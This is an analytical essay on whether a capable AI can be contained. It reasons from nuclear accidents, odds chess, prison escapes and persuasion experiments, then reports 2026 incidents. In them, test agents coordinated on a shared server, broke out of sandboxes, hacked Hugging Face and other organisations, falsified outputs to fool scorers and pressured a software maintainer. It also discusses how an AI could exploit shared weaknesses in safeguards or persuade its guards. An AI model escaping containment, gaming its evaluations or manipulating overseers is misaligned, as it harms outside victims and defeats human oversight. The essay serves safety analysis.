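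In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. He found many near misses, although the absence of accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the optimists. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

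Another of Sagan's cases involved a safeguard. In January 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, an American radar base in Greenland. The bomber was watching the base so that, if communications failed, its crew could say whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. If one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, it could have looked like a Soviet attack on the base.

Neither side has clearly won this argument. La Porte and his colleagues never claimed that their organisations could not fail, and Perrow's theory is hard to refute, since a system with no accident may not have had one yet. But carrier crews practise the same task thousands of times and quickly find out when they get it wrong. Officers who guard against accidental nuclear war can't learn that way, and neither can people containing an AI that could escape for good. On this point Sagan's evidence seems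 more relevant than that of La Porte and his colleagues.

### Predicted and actual meltdowns

Nuclear engineers have tried to calculate the chance of an accident before it happens. In 1957, with hardly any experience of large reactors, the US Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a catastrophic accident between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor-year, a 10,000-fold range. By 1975 American engineers could trace how individual pumps and valves might fail, and the government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years.

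The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, for which that estimate predicts about one meltdown. There have been three major accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If accidents happen independently and the expected number is one, the chance of three or more is 1 − *e*^−1 (1 + 1 + 1/2), or about 8%. Three accidents would be bad luck if the estimate was right, but they don't show that it was wrong.

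Counting reactors rather than accidents gives a different answer, because three cores melted at Fukushima, bringing the total to five. That is about one core per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the predicted rate. If the prediction were right, the chance of five or more would be only about 0.4%. The comparison is a little unfair because the study covered American designs, not Chernobyl's. On the other hand, the count leaves out smaller and experimental reactors such as Fermi 1, which would make the record worse.

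### Why layers fail together

Three accidents melted five cores because three of those cores were lost at Fukushima to a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami then flooded generators and electrical equipment across the site. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators kept working. If each generator had failed independently once in every 100 times it was needed, the chance of losing any particular twelve together would have been one in 10^24. The surviving generator, which was air-cooled and stood on higher ground, was different enough from the rest to keep working, and it supplied enough power to save two other reactors.

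The arithmetic matters just as much for an AI's container. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in a million demands. Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or once in 1,000 demands. The remaining failures coincide with probability 0.009^3, less than one in a million, which hardly affects the total. The container therefore fails about 1,000 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

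| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

When a shared cause can make every safeguard fail, adding a third safeguard lowers the failure rate by only about 7%, and a fourth barely lowers it further. Keepers would do better to look for what the safeguards have in common. For an AI, that might be a processor that runs every sandbox, or a manager who can overrule every alarm. It might also be an underestimate of what the model can do, which would lead keepers to make the network limits, monitoring and staffing all too weak.

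### Hazards that plan

A capable AI might look for a flaw that its safeguards share, which no virus has ever done. Suppose each of three safeguards is down for a random 1% of minutes, independently of the others. All three will be down together for about one minute in a million, or one minute every 23 months. An accident at a random moment would almost certainly miss that minute, but an AI that could tell when the safeguards were down could wait for it, and one that could interfere with them might not need to wait. Multiplying the failure rates can therefore greatly understate the risk, even when the faults are independent.

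Laboratories and nuclear plants have decades of practice, inspectors and detailed rules, yet they still leak. People containing a capable AI have less experience and may face a harder problem.

In some ways, though, an AI should be easier to contain, because its keepers can pause it. A stopped program does nothing, so they can take weeks to decide whether to restart it. The Fukushima reactors, by contrast, shut down as soon as the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat, which melted the cores. Pausing an AI helps only if its keepers notice the danger while they still control every copy.

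AI developers can also copy a model and run it from the same starting point as many times as their resources allow, changing one part of the containment each time to see which safeguards fail. Nuclear engineers can't repeatedly melt down a reactor to learn this.

Finally, developers can inspect an AI in ways that biologists can't inspect a virus loose in a building. Shooter's team tested cabinets, filters and the airflow through the ducts, but couldn't determine how smallpox had reached Janet Parker. Developers can record every input, output and number inside a model as it runs. They don't yet understand most of those numbers, but if they keep the records where the model can't alter them, they have a much better chance than Shooter's team did of finding out how an escape happened.

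## Can guards hold a prisoner cleverer than themselves?

A capable AI might look for a way out, unlike a virus or a reactor, and it might be better at finding routes than its keepers are at closing them. A guard can block a route only by thinking of it or by blocking a whole class of routes that includes it. A prisoner who searches better than the guard will find routes the guard has missed, and needs only one of them to be open.

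It is unfair to dismiss the argument that a cleverer prisoner would escape just because nobody can describe the escape in advance. An amateur chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, or he would play just as well, but he can predict that he will lose. However, his prediction is safe only because both players start with the same pieces, whereas guards and prisoners don't start with equal resources.

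### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines, physically or with rules, so that people could safely examine and use their results. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house, with limited access to data from outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within some years of their own time, these captives could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

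At that speed, the prisoner experiences five years in 2 minutes and 38 seconds of its masters' time. During a guard's eight-hour shift, it has more than 900 years to plan.

An AI's keepers have some control over how much thinking time it gets, because they decide how fast it runs and can stop it when they go home. More thinking time also doesn't supply missing facts. If the prisoner doesn't know whether the back door is locked, he may not be able to work it out in 900 years, though he can infer a lot from what his keepers ask and what they let him read.

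Vinge considered speed the weaker kind of superiority. He doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight, even if it ran very fast for a thousand years. Human guards may have a similar limit. Pausing an AI for a month gives them time to catch up, which helps if the AI is only faster, but may make no difference if it has found something they would never work out.

He also did not expect rules built into the machine to work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour those rivals.

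### Chess with pieces missing

Keepers can reply that they set the starting conditions. They design the container, decide what the AI sees and can switch it off. In chess, a big enough advantage outweighs any difference in skill. A beginner who has learned the method can checkmate a lone king with a king and queen, even against the best player in the world.

Odds chess, in which the stronger side starts with pieces missing, shows how big an advantage the weaker side needs. Leela Chess Zero is a program that plays far better than any human. Volunteers, including the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, have developed versions of it for odds games. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in these games, playing the best moves matters less than creating and maintaining tension. Leela will often give up more pawns to reach a position in which a human might make a mistake.

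In March 2024 the chess engine Leela Chess Zero played the grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024) describes a plan for ten games, at first with five minutes for each player plus three seconds a move, to find out how much time a strong grandmaster needs for an even match. Navara won 7 to 3. In the games with three minutes plus two seconds a move, he won 4.5 to 1.5 (a draw counts as half a point).

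Less than a year later, Leela again played without a knight at the same speed, but scored 8.5 out of 9 against Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), a discussion on a chess forum. Hikaru Nakamura, another of the best, then played three matches against Leela in 2025. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura lost 14 to 2 when Leela had no knight and 9.5 to 4.5 when it had no rook. He drew a match of even faster games in which it had no queen.

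Humans do much better with more time. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played the chess engine Leela, which started each game without one of its knights and replied almost instantly. Benjamin had an hour a game, plus 30 seconds a move. He led 4 to 3 with one game left, according to a message quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

 

Ratings from FIDE, the international chess federation, can be used to measure the effect. A player rated *d* points below his opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the points, which is 24% for a gap of 200 and 9% for a gap of 400. In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem, with an average rating of 2166, played 31 games against Leela, which started without a rook. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed (a few minutes for the whole game). According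 to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, the result expected of a player rated 2321. It had performed like a player rated 2909 when it gave the same handicap to some of the world's top 50 and both sides played blitz. Taking away the humans' time therefore made a very large difference, since a player rated 588 points below his opponent can expect only about 3% of the points.

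The table shows roughly how good a human has to be to score 50%. The figures are the project's estimates, except the one for a missing rook in blitz, which is based on Leela's measured performance.

| Leela starts without | Time limit | Human who would break even |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Long | Strong grandmaster (2600) |
| A rook | Long | International master (2400) |
| Two knights | Long | Strong club player (2000) |
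| A rook | Blitz | Stronger than nearly every grandmaster (2900) |
| A queen | Blitz | Nearly an international master |

In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a series of 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human only a knight. Nine international masters and several grandmasters failed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Jeffery Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day but eventually won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. He said it helped that he had already played many games against Leela without its queen.

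A handicap can overcome superhuman skill at chess, but it has to be larger than most people would guess, and a knight's advantage that was enough in 2024 was far from enough a year later. People with the advantage also still had to play well. In Jerusalem, nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with more than 90%. The winners found ways to simplify the position, which is also a good approach for anyone designing a container for an AI.

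A guard needs to do much better than break even. By the rating formula, a player must be rated about 800 points above the break-even level to expect 99% of the available game points, although nobody has shown that the formula holds at such odds. In one respect, though, chess makes the guard's job look harder than it is. A guard wants nothing to happen, so a draw is enough. Players in the 2026 challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela would usually repeat moves when it was far behind. They played on because only wins could earn the prize, much as keepers keep an AI running because they want something from it.

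Chess differs from containment because both players know every legal move. Leela can't put its queen back on the board or persuade its opponent to resign. An AI's keepers know only the moves they have thought of. Before 2018, a list of the ways one program could read another's memory would probably have left out the Meltdown attack. A large enough handicap beats any amount of cleverness when the rules are complete, but keepers who may have missed some moves can't be sure how large their advantage is.

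### Escapes from prison

Prisons are closer to the real problem, because prisoners can use routes that nobody has listed. During the Second World War, the German army sent Allied officers who had escaped from other camps to Colditz, a castle in Saxony, which let them share what they knew. At times the castle had more guards than prisoners. About 30 men still got home, though counts differ, partly because some escaped from hospitals or while being moved. Many others got out of the castle but were caught before crossing the hundreds of miles of hostile country around it.

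Alcatraz, an island prison in San Francisco Bay, held about 1,500 men between 1934 and 1963. Thirty-six of them tried to escape, in 14 attempts. Guards and police caught 23, six were shot dead, two drowned, and five disappeared and probably drowned. Even if all five survived, only about one prisoner in 300 got away.

ADX Florence in Colorado, the most secure American federal prison, opened in 1994 and had no escapes in its first 30 years. It held roughly 400 prisoners throughout, which comes to about 12,000 prisoner-years. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate is one per 4,000 prisoner-years.

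In 2015, escapes from two other high-security prisons depended on help. In Dannemora, New York, an employee smuggled in tools for two murderers. In Mexico, accomplices dug a tunnel about a mile long to reach the drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán. Police killed one of the New York prisoners and caught the other within about three weeks. Guzmán was free for six months.

These prisons had thick walls, many guards and few prisoners, and the prisoners were no more capable than the guards. When someone escaped, the police could usually find him because he was one person who needed food and somewhere to sleep. The people containing an AI may have equally strong barriers, and they can add guards by using other AI systems as monitors. But they may be running thousands of copies of an AI more capable than they are, and if a copy spreads to computers they don't control, they may be unable to recapture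 it.

An AI's keepers can erase its memory, which no prison governor can do to a prisoner. The three men who vanished from Alcatraz in 1962 had spent months preparing. A model that starts afresh every day, with no notes and no messages from other copies of itself, would have to devise and carry out its whole escape plan in a day.

### The AI-box games

An AI that can't break out of its containment might persuade someone to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing this with a game in which he played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. They talked by text for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay any gatekeeper who hadn't agreed to release the AI by the end. The payment was set at $10 in one game and $20 in the other, and Yudkowsky won both.

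Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so tricking him into typing the words doesn't count. Persuading him to accept a dangerous blueprint doesn't count either, though that might be enough for a real AI to escape. Other rules make the AI player's task easier. The gatekeeper has to keep talking and must decide without consulting friends. If he tests something the AI has given him, the AI player decides the result. If he asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week.

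Neither player may reveal what was said unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading the winning argument and deciding it would never have worked on them. But the secrecy also stops anyone from checking whether the argument would work on a trained guard or only on someone playing a game.

Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, for which people had offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two, and then stopped playing. The losing gatekeeper later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win, and he still supported boxing AI.

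Three wins in five games are weak evidence of how often this works. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 15% to 95%. They were far from random, since the first two had said they couldn't imagine any AI persuading them and the last three had volunteered to play for large sums. The games also don't establish that high stakes protect a gatekeeper, though that is plausible. If three wins fell at random among five games, the two low-stakes games would both be wins 30% of the time.

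Other people's games are just as hard to interpret. After one win, a player called Tuxedage wanted to know whether he had been skilful or lucky, so he played the two people who offered him the most money. He lost to both. One of those games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words.

Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Some gatekeepers did give in to an ordinary human, which is enough to refute the claim that none ever would, but the results can't show that a careful organisation would give in.

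*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a post on the same web forum, argues that the games used the wrong gatekeepers. Prison guards rarely release even clever prisoners. People who enjoy strange arguments about AI, and who change their minds when they hear a good one, may be much easier to persuade. The post suggests using guards or spies, who are trained or selected to keep their beliefs when someone argues against them.

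A commenter replies that most prisoners have little to offer a guard, who would almost certainly be punished for letting one go. An AI might be able to offer the guard a cure for his child's illness. Another commenter points out that a real gatekeeper could also face arrest, whereas in the game the AI player can declare that the gatekeeper won't be arrested. The Dannemora case suggests a different weakness, because the employee there made the escape possible by doing the prisoners favours, not by unlocking a door. A gatekeeper who would never release an AI might still pass on a file or leave a connection open.

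### AI against expert persuaders

Much better evidence on persuasion now exists, though not about guards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

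The human persuaders included 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Another 19 persuaders were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
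|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

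In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to an AI gave 21p more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7p more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true, and people were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false.

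### From donors to guards

Giving away 21p is very different from releasing a dangerous machine. The people in these experiments had little reason to resist and lost almost nothing by changing their minds. A guard would expect manipulation, have a rule to follow and risk his job by breaking it. An average change of 13 points on an opinion scale is therefore weak evidence of how often such a guard would give in.

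In other ways, the experiments may understate the danger. They used strangers and short conversations, whereas a guard might work with the same AI for months and come to rely on it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. The AI in their experiments could only argue, but a contained AI could try other kinds of pressure, as an AI agent did with a software maintainer in 2026. And a guard who needs technical information from the AI can't ignore its claims, even if he can't check them.

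The results also suggest that keepers could defend themselves by limiting the AI to 50 words a message and making it wait 90 seconds before replying. This would remove the advantage that the experiments measured, but it wouldn't make the AI harmless, since the limited AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. Keepers could also require a delay before anyone acts on a conversation. The AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, but nobody measured it overnight, so the experiments don't show whether a short delay would help.

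Guards also have to keep resisting persuasion over many conversations. Suppose an AI has one chance in 1,000 of persuading a guard to release it in any conversation, and 20 guards each talk to it once a day for 250 days. That is 5,000 conversations, and the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. If a second guard, equally resistant and deciding independently, must also agree to each release, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But if a tenth of the arguments that persuade the first guard would persuade anybody, it rises to about 39%. It would therefore be safer for the second guard to decide from a short request written by the first, without reading the conversation.

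## What happened when capable AI agents were confined in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents broke into organisations outside their containers during tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some exploited flaws in the container, while others found an internet connection that their testers had left open by mistake. No reported case involved an agent talking a guard into letting it out. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents first tried to get out nine weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, and staff had several chances to stop them.

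### Nine weeks of warnings

OpenAI published a technical report on the case in August 2026. Its agents worked in sandboxes that mostly had little or no internet access. The agents often needed extra software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal server, which could fetch things from outside.

On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using several files stored online. It couldn't open them, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent kept looking for another way and tried to reach the internet through the software server. It failed, but it left a file there. (Agents had written to the server at least once before, on 20 April, though OpenAI doesn't describe that as an attempt to get out.)

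On 12 May another agent needed a file it couldn't access. It guessed that some other agent might have the file and left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board for agents that OpenAI had assigned separate tasks.

By 26 May, agents had used what they learned from the board to reach the internet. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using the board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. The activity continued through June.

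On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the software server. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the network. They traced it to the test and worked out that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity crashed the server. On 5 July, staff found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, built a replacement, revoked the password the sandboxes had shared, and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

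According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders did not know at this point that the message board existed or why it mattered. Yet one team had seen it in May, and on-call staff had identified it in June. OpenAI had repaired a server but then gave the same kind of agent the same impossible tasks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached the internet through the new server. By that evening they had a new message board. On 9 July, two agents independently broke out of their sandboxes and took control of the machines hosting them. When the second one tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it got around them through the software server. The server was therefore a shared weakness that made several safeguards fail together. It connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart and let them past a network barrier that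 was otherwise working.

On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of publicly exposed Hugging Face login credentials and posted them on the board. The next day, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. They had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's machines less than 13 hours after running their first command on one. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, copied four private collections of source code, and taken credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. Hugging Face then shut them out.

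Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert. Over the next five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's machines. At 17:34 one of them solved the hacking problem it had been set, and three minutes later staff began stopping the test. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in. OpenAI realised from this that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in, and told the public a day later.

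This was about eight weeks after one of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. It also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is only mildly reassuring, because staff received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue.

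OpenAI handled recovery better than detection. The models ran on its computers throughout, so it could stop the agents by stopping the test. The agents had left tools and stolen data on other companies' systems, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they copied a model there. Stuart Russell told a conference in November that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That seems a fair description of what happened on 19 July, although OpenAI regained control and rebuilt the affected systems.

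### What the agents wanted

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI for six days, with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

They found that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents from 7 July. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

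In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used that way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

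Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject codes obtained that way. Hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the scorer, and many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the codes they already had. They broke into Hugging Face because they misunderstood how their test would be scored.

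OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, which is a slightly different motive. METR's figures are consistent with both motives. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records.

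Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned that it should carry on anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. METR found no agent that tried to warn a human, and only three to six that considered it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. This doesn't show that most agents would join such an attack, since the ones on the board had usually gone looking for ways to cheat.

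Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. This is relevant to the earlier dispute about whether a model would give up its own chance of escape to help a later model. These agents made a similar sacrifice for other agents running at the same time, though they stood to lose only a test result.

METR examined roughly 1,300 agent records and found that about 7% contained output an agent had falsified. The cases it found were small trials meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but METR couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI was referring only to its training runs. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2017 that a contained system might tamper with its tests, as these agents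 did on a small scale.

METR's remit covered only 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI responded, and what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators couldn't question the main model. They also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors, and METR could not rule out that they were deceptive. The count of agents on the board is probably more reliable than the account of their goals.

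### Escapes elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation, and three organisations were affected in total. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments. The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic found them in July. It had managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

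The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The model had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then realised that the target was real and stopped. This model was the newest of the three and behaved best, but Anthropic warns against reading much into three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

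The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports similar cases at Meta and Google. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company after a misconfiguration in a test that Irregular was running. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found publicly available login details in the other two.

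The British case mentioned earlier differed because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, according to the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report*. The technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) on his blog, dates the activity to 25 to 28 July. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 actions outside the test's scope in ten runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of harm. In a later review, Anthropic found it very difficult to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack, even by telling it that it was dealing with real people.

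Other disclosures followed through the autumn, and several involved work unrelated to testing hacking skills. Associated Press reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website marked it as spam. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June, but the public didn't learn of it until 24 September. The portal held only aggregate data, and the government said nobody's personal information had been accessed. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them.

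In October the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents the deliberately impossible task of obtaining the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, supposedly from a test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. It repeatedly told them never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website on 20 October, looking for administrators' login details and private records. Some posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

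Finally, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a container after its testers told it to try. This is evidence that the model could escape, but not that it would try without being told to. The table sorts the main cases by what let the agents reach the outside.

| What gave the agents a way out | Cases | How often, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Testers told the model to escape | Claude Mythos Preview | No meaningful rate |
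| Testers left a connection open by mistake | Anthropic, Meta, and probably Google | Anthropic: 6 of 141,006 runs |
| Agents exploited a flaw in the container | OpenAI and Hugging Face | About 700 of at least tens of thousands of agents |
| Testers allowed internet access | AISI, and apparently Trajectory Labs | AISI: 10 of 122 runs |

Anthropic's rate is about one run in 23,500, while AISI's is 8%, roughly 1,900 times higher. The difference isn't a reliable measure of how much more inclined AISI's agents were to misbehave. All of AISI's agents had internet access, whereas Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained it, and Anthropic hasn't said how many of those runs had an open connection. Anthropic was looking for break-ins, while AISI also included failed attempts. Nearly all of AISI's cases involved one model, so a different selection of models would have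 produced a much lower figure.

If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face. But the 700 attackers didn't decide independently, because they shared discoveries and gave one another instructions on a message board. There might have been far fewer attackers without the board, or more with a better one.

These rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's agent will do something similar. The testers had switched off safeguards and asked the models to hack. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI's agents had not been told explicitly what they were forbidden to do on the internet. A typical user gives an agent easier and more innocent work, with more safeguards. But these agents far outnumber those in tests, and fewer people study what they do.

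### Careless engineering?

According to the Associated Press, many critics of the industry blame these events on poor security. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, takes a similar view. He sorts the year's headlines into four kinds of failure and identifies infrastructure as the weak point in three of them. The fourth is Anthropic's controlled study of deliberately flawed sandboxes. Anthropic also considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

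Anthropic and Irregular could have checked whether the test machines were connected to the internet. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, let many sandboxes share one server and one password, and continued a test after tracing an alert to it. None of these mistakes depended on the AI being superhuman, and most would still have been mistakes if the sandboxes had held human hackers.

The incidents are unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful products, though according to Out-Law some commentators wondered whether they were. Hugging Face reported its break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible, and Google confirmed its cases only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

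An air gap would almost certainly have protected Hugging Face, if OpenAI had copied the necessary software in beforehand and cut every connection to the outside. It would also have protected the victims of the misconfigured tests. But a complete air gap has to enclose the computers running the model as well as the sandbox, which is expensive for a large model. It also doesn't protect the machines inside it. On 19 July the agents took over some of OpenAI's systems, and they could have tried to do the same within an air gap.

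Air-gapping only the hacking tests would not have covered several of the cases. OpenAI's agents first tried to get out while filling in a spreadsheet, and learned to leave one another messages while looking for a protein file. Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising ordinary tasks on web pages. Customers want agents that can use the internet, so companies train agents to use it and can't cut every agent off. AISI also chose to allow internet access, to learn what the models could do with it. It could have run a safer test, but it would have learned less about how the models behave online.

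So better engineering could have prevented the most serious break-ins, but using an air gap is not a complete answer. It also doesn't explain why agents assigned to fill in a spreadsheet were looking for a way out.

### Ways out as a means to an end

The other reading is that capable agents look for ways out because access is useful. Even an agent with no desire for freedom has reason to reach outside its container if its task seems impossible inside and something outside might help. Passwords, computing power and the help of other agents are useful for almost any task, so agents have reason to seek those too. Of the 100 agents METR classified, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure.

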